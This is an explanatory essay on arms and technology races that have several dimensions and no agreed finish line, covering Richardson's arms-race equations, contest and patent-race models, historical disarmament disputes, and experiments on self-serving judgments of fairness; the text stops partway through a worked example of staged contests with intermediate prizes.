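# Technology races with many dimensions and no agreed finish line

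## What is a race with many dimensions and no finish line?

A technology race is a rivalry in which each side tries to get ahead of the other or avoid falling behind, and the value of what one side achieves depends on what the other achieves. Firms race for inventions, and states race to build warships, missiles and rockets. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes arms races as lasting rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead each to acquire military capability in competition with the other. Smith also cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that the sporting metaphor is imperfect because arming states, unlike runners, have no clear start or finish.

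A dimension (or axis) is one measurable respect in which rivals can be ahead or behind, such as the number of warships or the accuracy of missiles. A lead is the distance by which one rival is ahead on a given dimension. Parity is equality by some stated measure, and the choice of measure matters because two navies with the same number of ships can differ greatly in tonnage. A finish line is an event that both sides recognise and after which further effort cannot change who has won. There is one answer to who is ahead on a single dimension, but across several dimensions there is a clear answer only if one side is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one (dominance), or if both sides accept a formula that combines the dimensions into a single number (an index).

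A race without a finish line can still stop. The rivals may go to war, run out of money or lose interest. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1951) counted three great arms races up to his own day. The first two had ended in the wars of 1914 and 1939, and the third was "still going on". In the first two, neither side had been building towards a finish line that would have settled the contest.

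### Four kinds of race

Two questions sort races: whether capability has one dimension or many, and whether an event ends the race.

| | An event ends the race | No event ends the race |
|---|---|---|
| **One dimension** | Two firms seeking the same patent | Britain keeping its fleet as large as the next two combined |
| **Many dimensions** | The race to land a crew on the Moon | The Soviet–American nuclear competition |

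The patent race is the economists' model case of a race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) treat the first firm to make the discovery as the winner. They measure firms' positions on a single dimension, expected time to discovery, and a firm is behind if it can expect to take longer than its rival when both spend the same. In their models, a follower with no hope of becoming the favourite drops out. This is one form of the discouragement effect, the tendency of a player who has fallen behind to cut effort.

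Even in real patent races, competitors may learn only afterwards where the finish line was. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) looked for similar modern cases in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* and found that 10 to 11 per cent of patents came out of a race. But the American patent office publishes an application no sooner than 18 months after its earliest priority date, usually the filing date, so a firm can keep racing without knowing it has lost. The office then typically takes about three years to decide what the winner's patent covers, and the loser often keeps a narrower patent on whatever the winner did not claim.

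Britain's naval race before the First World War had one dimension, fleet size, and no finish line. British policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so any rival could raise the target by building more ships. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) studies the commercial equivalent, in which two firms innovate repeatedly and their standing is the difference in their number of innovations.

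The Moon race shows a government choosing a finish line. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, assessed the candidates in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He gave the United States no chance of being first to put a laboratory for several crew in orbit, because Soviet flights had already shown that capability. The United States led in communications and weather satellites. A crewed Moon landing required a large new rocket and much other new technology, and Dryden doubted that the Soviets had a very great head start on it. Aiming for a landing in 1967 would raise the cost of the ten-year space programme from $22.3 billion to $33.7 billion. Johnson (1961), in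 *Evaluation of Space Program*, named a lunar landing as the first dramatic project in which the United States could win. A side that trails on the most visible dimension has good reason to propose a finish line distant enough to give it time to catch up.

The finish line in the Moon race affected Soviet decisions after the Americans crossed it. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Soviet Race to the Moon*, the historian Asif Siddiqi recounts that Nikita Khrushchev approved a Soviet landing project in August 1964 and that its giant rocket failed on all four launches. The Soviet government cancelled the project in May 1974, although most of its engineers expected the next two launches to succeed, because it saw no use in paying to reach a place the Americans had reached five years before. Soviet officials denied until 1989 that they had ever competed. The Space Review's *Why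 did so many of us believe* (2008) contrasts the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov's open statement in April 1966 that Soviet crews were preparing for the journey with the academician Sedov's claim in October 1969 that Moscow had never announced any such plan. Because a loser can deny in public that there was a finish line, the cancellation is better evidence than the officials' statements that the Soviet leadership had recognised one.

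The nuclear competition between the same two powers had no such event. It had many dimensions, such as the number of warheads and the accuracy of missiles, and a country could lead on one while trailing on another. A race like this has no point at which to stop and no single measure of who is winning.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical account of a race without a finish line is Richardson's. He was a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, and he began there to write the causes of war as equations. Let x and y stand for the arms of two rival nations at time t. Then:

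dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the upper equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first nation's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms. Richardson called k a "defence coefficient", and the larger it is, the faster the nation arms in response to each rival weapon. The term −ax is fatigue. Arms cost money, and the more of them a nation already has, the harder it finds the next increase. The constant g is grievance, which doesn't depend on either nation's arms. It is positive for a dissatisfied nation and negative for a contented one. In the lower equation, l, b and h are the corresponding terms for the rival.

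If both nations scrap all their arms but still have grievances, x and y are zero, while dx/dt equals g and dy/dt equals h. Both rates are positive, so rearmament starts immediately. Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament without satisfaction does not last.

Whether the race settles depends on how strongly each side's arms come back to it through the other. Suppose the rival adds one unit of arms and holds there. The first nation goes on building until its extra fatigue cancels its extra alarm, which happens after it has added k/a units. The rival answers each of those with l/b units of its own. The original unit has therefore returned as kl/ab units. If kl is smaller than ab, each echo is weaker than the one before and arms settle. If kl is larger than ab, each echo is stronger and arms can grow without limit. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the balance point:

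x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, with time in years, then kl is 1 and ab is 4, so the race settles at (20 + 10)/3 = 10 units each. Starting from nothing, each side has 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three. If neither had reacted to the other, each would have stopped at 5, so the rivalry doubles the level each side reaches but does not make it grow without limit. If the coefficients are swapped, so that k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, and the grievances stay the same, each side has about 17 units after one year, 191 after three and 1,474 after five.

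The test of kl against ab does not include grievance, so two nations with no quarrel can still end up in a runaway arms race. If the runaway coefficients stay the same but both nations are contented, with g = h = −10, the balance point is 10 units each, and it is unstable. Both nations disarm if they start at 9 units each, but arm without end if they start at 11. *Arms and Insecurity*, Richardson's main book on the subject, includes the remark that much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness.

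Richardson tried the equations on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces the calculation. The two alliances were of similar size, so Richardson set k = l and a = b. Adding the equations gives a total that grows at the rate (k − a) times itself, plus a constant. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Yearly growth plotted against the total lies close to a straight line, with a slope of 0.73 per year and zero growth at about £195 million. The positive slope means that k exceeds a, which is the runaway case. Subtracting £195 million from each year's total leaves £4, 10, 20, 44 and 94 million, more than doubling every year.

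Richardson counted trade with the other side as negative arms, so he read the £195 million as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. On this reading, Europe in 1909 was just past the point that separated a move towards union from an arms race. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport notes in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* that this implies slightly fewer arms or a little more trade might have moved the continent towards union.

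Four data points are little evidence for that claim. Rapoport finds the fit "less than impressive" given how many constants Richardson was free to adjust. Smith raises a more serious problem, which is that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's own arms industry drove it, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Later statistical work has found limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

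The outcome also depends on what the rivals react to. Richardson tried a version in which each nation responds to the gap between the two arsenals, with K(y − x) in place of ky. That version always settles, whatever the values of the positive constants. He thought it inadequate on its own, because arms races do occur. But in this family of models, a nation that wants only to close a gap is much less dangerous than one that fears the size of its rival's arsenal.

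### One number, and no choices

The letters x and y can stand for almost anything. Smith lists military spending, warships, warheads, missile accuracy and hostility, and adds that the two need not measure the same thing, as when castle builders raced against the makers of siege engines. But each side's strength has to be one number, so somebody must first decide how to combine a navy with an air force, or warheads with accuracy. Spending is the usual choice, but it is a poor measure because countries differ in how much capability they get for their money, and the comparison can shift with the exchange rate. If one government watches its rival's warheads while the rival watches missile accuracy, no single pair of x and y describes what either is reacting to.

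The equations also do not model decisions. Richardson described them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and elsewhere called the treatment a caricature. Game theory instead assumes players who think about their own interests and about each other.

Game theory's basic model of rivalry is the contest, in which players spend effort they cannot recover, win or lose. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, gives each player's payoff as the chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of effort. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100, and each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total effort. If both spend 5, each expects 50 − 5 = 45. But either could spend 20 instead, win with probability 80 per cent, and expect 60, so spending 5 each is not stable. If both spend 25, each expects only 25, but neither can do better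 by changing alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. As the example shows, it can leave everyone worse off than restraint would. The survey also allows the chance of winning to be read as a share of the prize, which suits races that nobody ever finally wins.

Sometimes no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, imagines two states that may each build one unit of arms per period and may then attack, where an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least 1.5 times the defender's arms. If the states have 5 units and 4, and only the stronger builds, it will have 6 units to 4 and can conquer the weaker. Expecting that, the weaker should build. But if the weaker is going to build, the stronger gains nothing from a sixth unit and should save the money. The weaker then has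 no need to build either, which again gives the stronger a reason to build. The equilibrium is therefore a mixed strategy, in which each state builds with a probability that makes the other indifferent between building and not building. When arms are cheap, or the states care a lot about the future, the weaker state almost always builds and the stronger almost never does, so the two move back towards equality.

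In Fearon's model, two states start with no arms and build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, they stop at one unit each. If it needs twice as many, they stop at two, at 1.5 times they stop at three, and at 1.1 times they stop at eleven. As the required advantage shrinks to nothing, they build in every period and never fight. Far-sighted players can therefore also end up in a race with no finish line.

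The security dilemma partly drives these races. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both may end up poorer and no more secure. Richardson's contented nations, at 11 units each, are in the same position without realising it.

The states in Fearon's model make choices, but they still count arms in a single unit, and each can see exactly how many the other has. Dropping both simplifications raises three questions. How do rivals behave when the race has no end and they can compete in many fields at once? How do they argue over who is ahead when each can point to a different measure? If they wanted to slow down together, what could an agreement count, and how would each side check that the other was keeping it?

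## Why can each side find a measure on which it is behind?

When a race has more than one dimension, a country's capability is a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and two such lists cannot always be ranked. Suppose power A has 10 heavy warships and 4 submarines, while power B has 6 heavy warships and 7 submarines. A leads by 4 warships and B leads by 3 submarines, so neither leads on both.

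If A were not behind on any axis, it would either dominate B or have exactly the same forces. So when the forces differ and neither side dominates, A must be behind on at least one axis. The same reasoning applies to B, so both can truthfully complain of being behind on some axis.

### How often does one side lead on everything?

Suppose an independent fair coin toss decides who leads on each of n axes. A leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^n, and so does B, so the chance that one side leads on every axis is 2^(1−n). That is 1/2 for two axes, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

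Real axes are rarely independent. A rich country can afford more of most things, so a lead on one axis usually makes a lead on another more likely. Suppose the lead on each axis is the sum of two random parts, one common to all the axes (such as the size of the economy) and one specific to that axis. If all the parts are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the leads on any two axes have a correlation of 1/2. A then leads on every axis only if the common part plus A's lowest axis-specific part is above zero. The chance of that is 1/(n + 1), and B has the same chance, so one side dominates with probability 2/(n + 1). That is 2/3 for two axes, 1/3 for five and 2/11 for ten. Correlation therefore makes dominance far more common, but with ten axes each side still trails on at least one about four times in five. Dominance becomes certain only as the correlation approaches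 1.

Measures can also be negatively correlated, because money spent on warships can't be spent on submarines. If two powers have equal budgets, pay the same prices and spend everything, neither can match the other on every measure and beat it on some, because that force would cost more. Rivals with equal means are therefore the most certain to each be behind on some measure.

The number of measures is partly a choice. Suppose that A has ten heavy warships, nine old and one new, while B has six, two old and four new. B trails on heavy warships but leads on new ones. A government can usually find a gap by dividing the categories more finely, and it can hide one by merging them.

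### Weights

Ranking the two sides overall requires combining the axes into an index. If the first axis has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, A scores 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w and B scores 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w. A is ahead when 4 + 6w > 7 − w, that is, when w is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight on heavy warships | A's score | B's score | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 | B |
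| 3/7 | 6.57 | 6.57 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 6.3 | A |

The two governments can agree on every ship and still each believe that they are losing, because they weigh the axes differently. If A's planners use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they find A behind by 0.9, while B's planners, using 0.7 and 0.3, find B behind by 1.9.

The result of weighting the measures equally depends on the units, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. If the governments counted torpedo tubes instead of submarines, at two tubes a boat, the forces would be (10, 8) for A and (6, 14) for B, and equal weights would put B ahead by 10 to 9.

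The history of war has so far been little help in finding weights that predict who wins. *Arms Racing, Coercion and War* (Shortt, 2009) cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that even widely accepted indicators of power pick the winner of a war no better than coin flips. A better index may exist, but neither side can point to one that its rival has to accept.

### Matching on every axis

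A government that cannot decide how much weight to give each measure may try not to be behind on any of them. If both governments do this, A builds 3 submarines, B builds 4 heavy warships, and both end at (10, 7). Together they have paid for seven more vessels without either gaining a lead.

The two sides can reach the same point even if each wants only to draw level by its own index. Suppose each index gives one type of ship a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. A builds submarines and B builds heavy warships, because those count most in their own indices. If fractions of a ship are possible, A goes from 4 submarines to 5.3, B responds by going from 6 warships to 9.3, A goes to 6.7, and B goes to 9.9. The steps shrink as both fleets approach 10 warships and 7 submarines. Each unit that one side adds leads the other to add 0.3/0.7 units, or about 0.43. After a full round, the resulting addition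 is 18 per cent of the original, so the exchange settles, as in Richardson's stable case.

The race settles only because each side is content to draw level. If each wants to be one unit ahead on every axis, B answers (10, 7) with (11, 8), A answers that with (12, 9), and the race never settles, because they cannot both be ahead on the same axis. Even if only one side wants a margin, the race continues as long as the other insists on parity. It can settle only where, on each axis, one side accepts being behind by at least as much as the other wants to be ahead. Britain demanded such a margin when it required its navy to match the next two combined. This example has no equivalent of Richardson's fatigue term, however, and in practice the cost may stop one side before any agreement does.

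### Ahead on most measures

Instead of weighing the axes, the rivals could count them, and call a power ahead if it leads on more than half. With three powers this can produce a circle:

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Q** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **R** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

P leads Q on axes 1 and 3. Q leads R on axes 1 and 2. But R leads P on axes 2 and 3, so each power leads one rival and trails the other on two of the three axes, and none is in front overall. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, with voters in place of axes.

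Circles are possible but uncommon. If the three powers' order on each axis is random and independent of the others, a circle appears in 1 in 18 cases with three axes, and in nearly 9 per cent of cases with very many axes. But a government with two rivals can be in this position even if its figures are correct. If P's leaders compare themselves only with R, they will feel threatened, and if P then builds enough to pass R on axis 2, it will also reduce Q's lead over P on that axis.

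### Why dwell on the gap?

Each side can find a measure on which it trails, but that doesn't explain why a government would dwell on that measure when it could just as well look at the one where it leads.

One reason is worst-case planning. A's planners do not know which weapons will decide the next war, so they may prepare for the war that would suit them least, one fought entirely with submarines, where A has 4 and B has 7. By the same reasoning, B's planners prepare for a war of heavy ships, where B has 6 and A has 10. Such planners judge their force by the measure on which it compares worst and are satisfied only when it trails on none, which drives both sides to (10, 7).

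Negotiation can encourage this way of thinking. In a 1928 speech, Winston Churchill, then Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, complained that two years of talk about disarmament had forced governments to examine "all sorts of imaginary and immature possibilities" that would never come about if the great democracies had their way. He also objected that the talk had given military matters more prominence than the peaceful state of the world warranted (reproduced in International Churchill Society, *August 24, 1928*, 1928).

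Countries with different geography and missions can be right to weigh the same capabilities differently. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932, Italy's delegate Dino Grandi proposed giving up heavy artillery, large warships and military aircraft before discussing anything else. Anatoly Lunacharsky, a member of the Soviet delegation, told a party meeting in Moscow that March how the French had reacted. According to Lunacharsky (1932), in *The great master of the game of "pacifism"*, French experts pointed out that Genoa, Milan and Turin lay close to Italy's northern borders and that its large cities were on the sea. Italy would therefore gain if every country lost its air force, however strong its own was. An equal number of bombers on each side would have left Italy more exposed than France, so Italian planners had reason to weigh bombers heavily even if Italy had as many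 as any other country.

Britain and France disagreed about submarines for similar reasons. British speakers called the submarine inhumane and recalled its attacks on merchant and passenger ships in the First World War. French speakers defended it as the fleet of a country that could not afford cruisers. Lunacharsky thought both were really talking about the naval balance between them, since France could not have stood up to Britain at sea without submarines. He wanted to show that the whole conference was a sham, so his account is better evidence of what the delegations proposed than of why. But a country that depends on sea trade does have more to fear from submarines, even if its delegates also have other motives.

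Groups within a government may also favour particular measures. Suppose one service runs A's warships and another runs its submarines. The submarine service is behind by 3 and could gain a larger budget by reporting the gap. The warship service leads by 4 and has less reason to publicise the comparison. In B, the warship service is the one behind, so it may have more reason to report. A cabinet that gets its information from its own services can then hear mostly about gaps, even if every report is accurate. This resembles Smith's explanation, offered as an alternative to Richardson's, that a country's own arms industry drives its spending.

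### The animals' disarmament conference

Claiming to be behind is also useful in bargaining, because it is a reason for the other side to give something up. The best-known illustration is a fable that people often credit to the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga. TIME's *The Bear's Plan* gives his version from the Geneva conference in 1932. The lion looks at the eagle and calls for abolishing talons, the tiger looks at the elephant and calls for abolishing tusks, and each animal in turn proposes to abolish "the weapons he did not have". Finally, the bear suggests abolishing everything except the universal embrace.

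Churchill had told the story more than three years earlier, in the speech that complained of imaginary possibilities. The society's title gives a date in August, but the text is dated 24 October 1928, at Aldersbrook. *Mr. Churchill's Fable*, a London cable of 25 October in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, confirms the October date by reporting that Churchill had spoken to constituents "last evening". Madariaga told a version on 25 February 1932, after the conference's General Committee had rejected a Soviet plan for complete disarmament. The report of that day in Papers Past, *Disarmament Conference*, says he attributed the fable to a statesman of the British Empire, whom people understood to be Churchill. The Soviet delegate, Maxim Litvinov, laughed heartily with everyone else.

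In Churchill's original, unlike in the retelling, the animals defend the weapons they have as well as arguing against those they lack, and they form parties according to their weapons. The rhinoceros wants to ban teeth but keep horns, which it calls mainly defensive, and the buffalo, the stag and the hedgehog vote with it. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws as honourable and ancient. By the end, the talk of horns and teeth has made the animals look at one another "in a very nasty way", and the keepers have to lead them back to their cages.

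Grandi's proposal closely resembled the fable. Lunacharsky reported that Italy's heavy artillery was weak and its large warships were "old troughs", so the plan would have weakened Italy little and France a great deal. He also reported that the United States pressed for radical cuts in armies but would discuss navies only within the Washington Treaty of 1922, which allowed it a fleet equal to Britain's. When the American delegate Hugh Gibson moved in April 1932 to scrap tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas, the French premier André Tardieu objected that the plan covered only land weapons, whereas France held that all armaments depended on one another.

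Germany's position was different, because the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed it and it trailed on nearly every measure. Its delegates asked the others to disarm as well. According to Lunacharsky, influential groups in Germany would have been unpleasantly surprised if the others had agreed, because they wanted permission to rearm. A demand for parity doesn't specify whether the stronger side should disarm or the weaker side should arm.

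France asked for security first and disarmament afterwards. Lunacharsky objected that no instrument could show whether French fear was real or pretended. The same difficulty applies to any government that stresses a measure on which it is behind, since a frightened government and a calculating one would say the same thing.

### Self-serving judgements of fairness

A third possibility is that the government is neither frightened nor pretending. People tend to believe sincerely in whichever standard of fairness gives them more, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

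In a small 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, students' judgments of fair pay shifted in their own favor, even with just two standards to choose from. The researchers told students that one person had worked 7 hours and been paid $25, and asked what another person who had worked 10 hours should get. Equal pay per person would give $25, and equal pay per hour would give $35.71. Students who imagined having worked the longer shift said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined having worked the shorter one said $30.29.

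The evidence closest to an argument over parity comes from pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards point to what comparable districts pay. Each side can choose which districts to call comparable. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) predicted that unions would list better-paid districts than the boards did, and that strikes would be more common where the two lists were further apart. Chen and Krakovsky report in *Why a Good Deal Can Seem Unfair* that the average salaries on the two lists differed by $711 a year, or 2.4 per cent of a teacher's pay, when the average raise was below 5 per cent. They also report that strikes were more likely where neighbouring districts varied more, which gave each side a wider choice of comparisons.

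Their worked example shows how two reasonable offers can fail to meet. Teachers earning $35,000 compare themselves with a district that pays $36,700 and ask for $36,400 as a compromise. The board compares them with a district that pays $36,000, and offers $36,200, which it considers generous. Each side has conceded something from its own benchmark, and each thinks the other is being unreasonable.

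The Pennsylvania negotiators had real interests at stake, so it is hard to tell from that study whether they believed what they said or said it because it helped their side. Studies of working lawyers have a related problem, because lawyers choose which side to work for and may choose the one they already think is right (Spamann 2024). Experiments avoid this by assigning people to sides at random.

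Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff, who was claiming $100,000, and the other to play the defendant. They told the students that a judge had read the same pages and made an award, and asked each student to guess the amount before bargaining. Accurate guesses earned money or marks. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

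In the 26 pairs that went straight to bargaining, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. The students in the other 23 pairs first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and one pair (4 per cent) failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

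*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with the same case, in which 80 undergraduates and 80 law students guessed the award and said what settlement would be fair. The plaintiffs' guesses at the award were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. The experimenters chose a case with many facts and good arguments for both sides because they expected more bias there than in a simple dispute.

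In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) tested that expectation with a simulated labour dispute. Negotiators' views of a fair outcome became more self-serving when they had more background information and when the two sides had unequal strike costs, although the bias shrank after they bargained. A rivalry with many dimensions also involves a lot of information and unequal positions. Learning more about each other's forces may therefore widen the two sides' disagreement about parity, because each has more facts to select from.

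Later studies suggest that the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the case and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their role while reading again settled less often, but by a much smaller margin than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the new data clearly favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The experimenters still counted the replication as a success, because the difference ran in the same direction and was explained by how students weighed the legal arguments.

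The remedy also has limits. Stark and Milyavsky gave the case to 468 students at twelve American law schools. Listing the weaknesses of their side made the students' predictions of the award less biased, but their views of what would be fair stayed just as biased. In another study they describe, the exercise did not work on practising lawyers with real cases. A government that complains of a gap could do the equivalent by listing the axes on which it leads. That might improve its forecast of how a war would go, but on this evidence it would do less to change its idea of what parity requires.

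### The opposite tendency

Governments also boast of being ahead. With the same ships as before, if A weights the axes 0.7 and 0.3 while B weights them 0.3 and 0.7, A finds itself ahead by 1.9 and B finds itself ahead by 0.9. This has psychological support too. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Social Comparisons in Negotiation*, people prefer to compare themselves with those nearby who seem to have achieved less, because this helps their self-esteem.

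The Pennsylvania teachers did the reverse and compared themselves with people who earned more. The two findings are consistent if people choose comparisons to suit their purpose, comparing themselves with those who are better off when they want a raise and with those who are worse off when they want to feel successful. A government will then tend to stress the measure on which it trails when it is asking for money or a larger treaty quota, and the one on which it leads when it wants to deter an enemy, reassure voters or impress an ally. It can do both in the same week for different audiences.

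A government that believes it is ahead has less reason to build, but boasting carries its own risk, because two governments that both expect to win have less reason to compromise. The students in the accident case were overconfident in this way, with each side expecting the judge to favour it. In *Creating Convergence*, the two sides' guesses differed on average by $6,562 in the pairs that settled and by $41,800 in the pairs that did not.

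It is hard to tell from public statements which tendency is at work. At Geneva in 1932, by Lunacharsky's account, Japan's delegate called for extreme limits on bombers while Japanese bombers were destroying Chinese cities. Japan was proposing to restrict a weapon it was using, which fits neither tendency. What a government pays to build is a better guide to how much weight it gives each measure.

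## How do rivals behave when a race has stages, or never ends?

A player that has fallen behind can try harder or give up, and a leader can press on or relax. Economists have worked out when each happens, mainly for firms racing to make a discovery, but the same models cover wars, election campaigns and tennis matches. Many of these models divide the race into stages, each with its own winner. How hard a player fights at a stage depends on its stake, which is how much better off it would be after winning the stage than after losing it. Two players can want the final prize equally and still have very different stakes in the next stage.

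### Giving up when behind

In 1987 the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers published a model of a patent race that much later work builds on. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, describe it as a sequence of contests between two firms. A firm that spends more on research is more likely to win each contest, though luck also plays a part, and the first firm to win a set number gets the patent. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, writes that such models predict the follower will spend less than the leader and so tend to fall further behind. In a model without luck that Harris and Vickers published in 1985, the slightest advantage for one firm makes the other drop out at once.

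Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, explains the laggard's behaviour by working backwards from the end of the race. The earlier contest, in which players compete for a prize of 100 and each player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, can be extended into a race with several stages. If each player needs one more win, the race is the same as the original contest, so both spend 25 and expect 25 after costs.

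Now suppose the leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. If the leader wins the next stage, it gets 100. If it loses, the two are level, which is worth 25 to it, so its stake is 75. The laggard gets nothing if it loses and draws level if it wins, so its stake is 25. With these stakes, the leader spends about 14 and the laggard about 5, and the laggard wins the stage one time in four. It would then have an even chance of winning the deciding stage, so its chance of winning the race is one in eight.

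If the laggard needs three wins, its stake falls to about 1.6 and its chance of winning the next stage falls to 1 in 22. The two players' joint spending on a stage is 50 when each needs one win, about 19 when the laggard needs two, and 1.5 when it needs three. In this discouragement effect, the laggard spends little because a win would only take it into an expensive contest on equal terms, and the leader can spend less because it faces so little opposition.

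The same effect raises spending when the players are level, because whoever wins the next stage will then face a weaker opponent. If each needs two wins, neither can take the prize at the next stage, but each still has about 66 at stake in it. Doraszelski summarizes this type of race as a short, intense battle at the start, after which the winner finishes the project more or less undisturbed.

Fudenberg and colleagues found two conditions under which a follower stays in the race as long as the leader is not too far ahead. One is that the research has separate steps, so a follower may still jump past the leader. The other is that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond. Secrecy can therefore prolong a race that would end if both sides could see the gap.

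### When knowledge accumulates

In Doraszelski's own model the laggard can end up working harder than the leader. Two firms seek a discovery that either could make at any moment. Each has a stock of knowledge, z, which grows with its current research effort, u, and fades over time as staff leave and skills decay. Its chance of making the discovery in the next instant is proportional to

h = λu + γz^ψ

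Here λ measures how much current effort helps and γ how much past effort helps. The exponent ψ sets whether each extra unit of knowledge adds more than the one before (ψ above 1) or less (ψ below 1). If γ is zero, past effort is irrelevant, as many earlier models assumed. The firm's best level of effort is

u = [λ(P − V) + V′]^(1/(η − 1))

where P is the value of the patent, V is the value of the firm's present position in the race, V′ is the value of one more unit of knowledge, and η, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply costs rise with effort. The important term is P − V, the gain from making the discovery now instead of carrying on. A firm that knows a lot has a good chance of success even if it does little more, so V is already high and it has less to gain from extra effort. The laggard's V is lower, so it has more to gain.

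Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect, and in the model it leads the follower to work harder than the leader as the race goes on. The follower may still work less early in the race if ψ is above 1. When its rival's knowledge grows, a firm works harder if it already knows enough itself and eases off if it does not. The model also differs from the staged races in that the firms' total spending is not always highest when they are level. The equations have no exact solution, so these results come from numerical approximations of particular cases, although Doraszelski shows that the reasoning extends beyond them.

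The two kinds of model disagree because they differ in how a laggard can win. In a staged race, a laggard that wins a stage has usually only moved closer to its rival. In Doraszelski's race, any unit of effort might win the whole prize immediately, however much the rival knows. A government that trails in building a fleet is more like the laggard in a staged race, because it can't skip the ships in between, while a government whose scientists are looking for a single breakthrough is more like the laggard in Doraszelski's.

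Doraszelski gives two examples of rivals who did not give way. When the chip designer Transmeta released a processor that used very little power in 2000, Intel promised to match its power consumption in the first half of 2001. When Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and Celera, which had started as the underdog, finished a draft in 2000. Two selected cases are weak evidence, but Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies in which at least some lagging firms tried to catch up.

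### Prizes along the way

Konrad and Kovenock keep the stages and the finish line but add an intermediate prize, Δ, which the winner of each stage receives even if they lose the race. In research, this prize might be a discovery that cuts costs elsewhere in the firm. In Formula One, the winner of a single Grand Prix gains prestige and sponsorship as well as points towards the championship.

Each stage is an all-pay auction, in which the player who makes the greater effort always wins and neither player recovers the effort spent. As in Fearon's model of arming, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players choose their efforts at random, within limits set by the smaller of the two players' stakes.

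Let A(i, j) be what the race is worth to player A when A still needs i wins and B needs j, counting all future prizes and costs, and let B(i, j) be the same for player B. Then:

A's stake = A(i − 1, j) − A(i, j − 1) + Δ

B's stake = B(i, j − 1) − B(i − 1, j) + Δ

A player's stake in a stage is the value of its position after a win minus the value after a loss, plus the intermediate prize. If S is the smaller stake and L the larger, the player with the smaller stake wins with probability S/(2L), and the two players spend a total of (S/2)(1 + S/L) on average. The race is worth to each player its value after losing the stage, plus any amount by which its stake exceeds its rival's. The values at the finish line are known, so these rules give the values one win away, then two wins away, and so on back to the start.

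Suppose both players value the final prize at 100 and Δ is 20. If each needs one more win, each has a stake of 120. Together they spend an average of 120, which equals the stake, so neither expects a net gain.

If A needs one win and B needs two, A gets 120 by winning the stage. If B wins, the two are level, which is worth nothing to either, so B gets only the intermediate prize of 20. A's stake is therefore 120 and B's is 20. B wins the stage with probability 20/240, or 1 in 12. A's position is worth 120 − 20 = 100, as much as the final prize.

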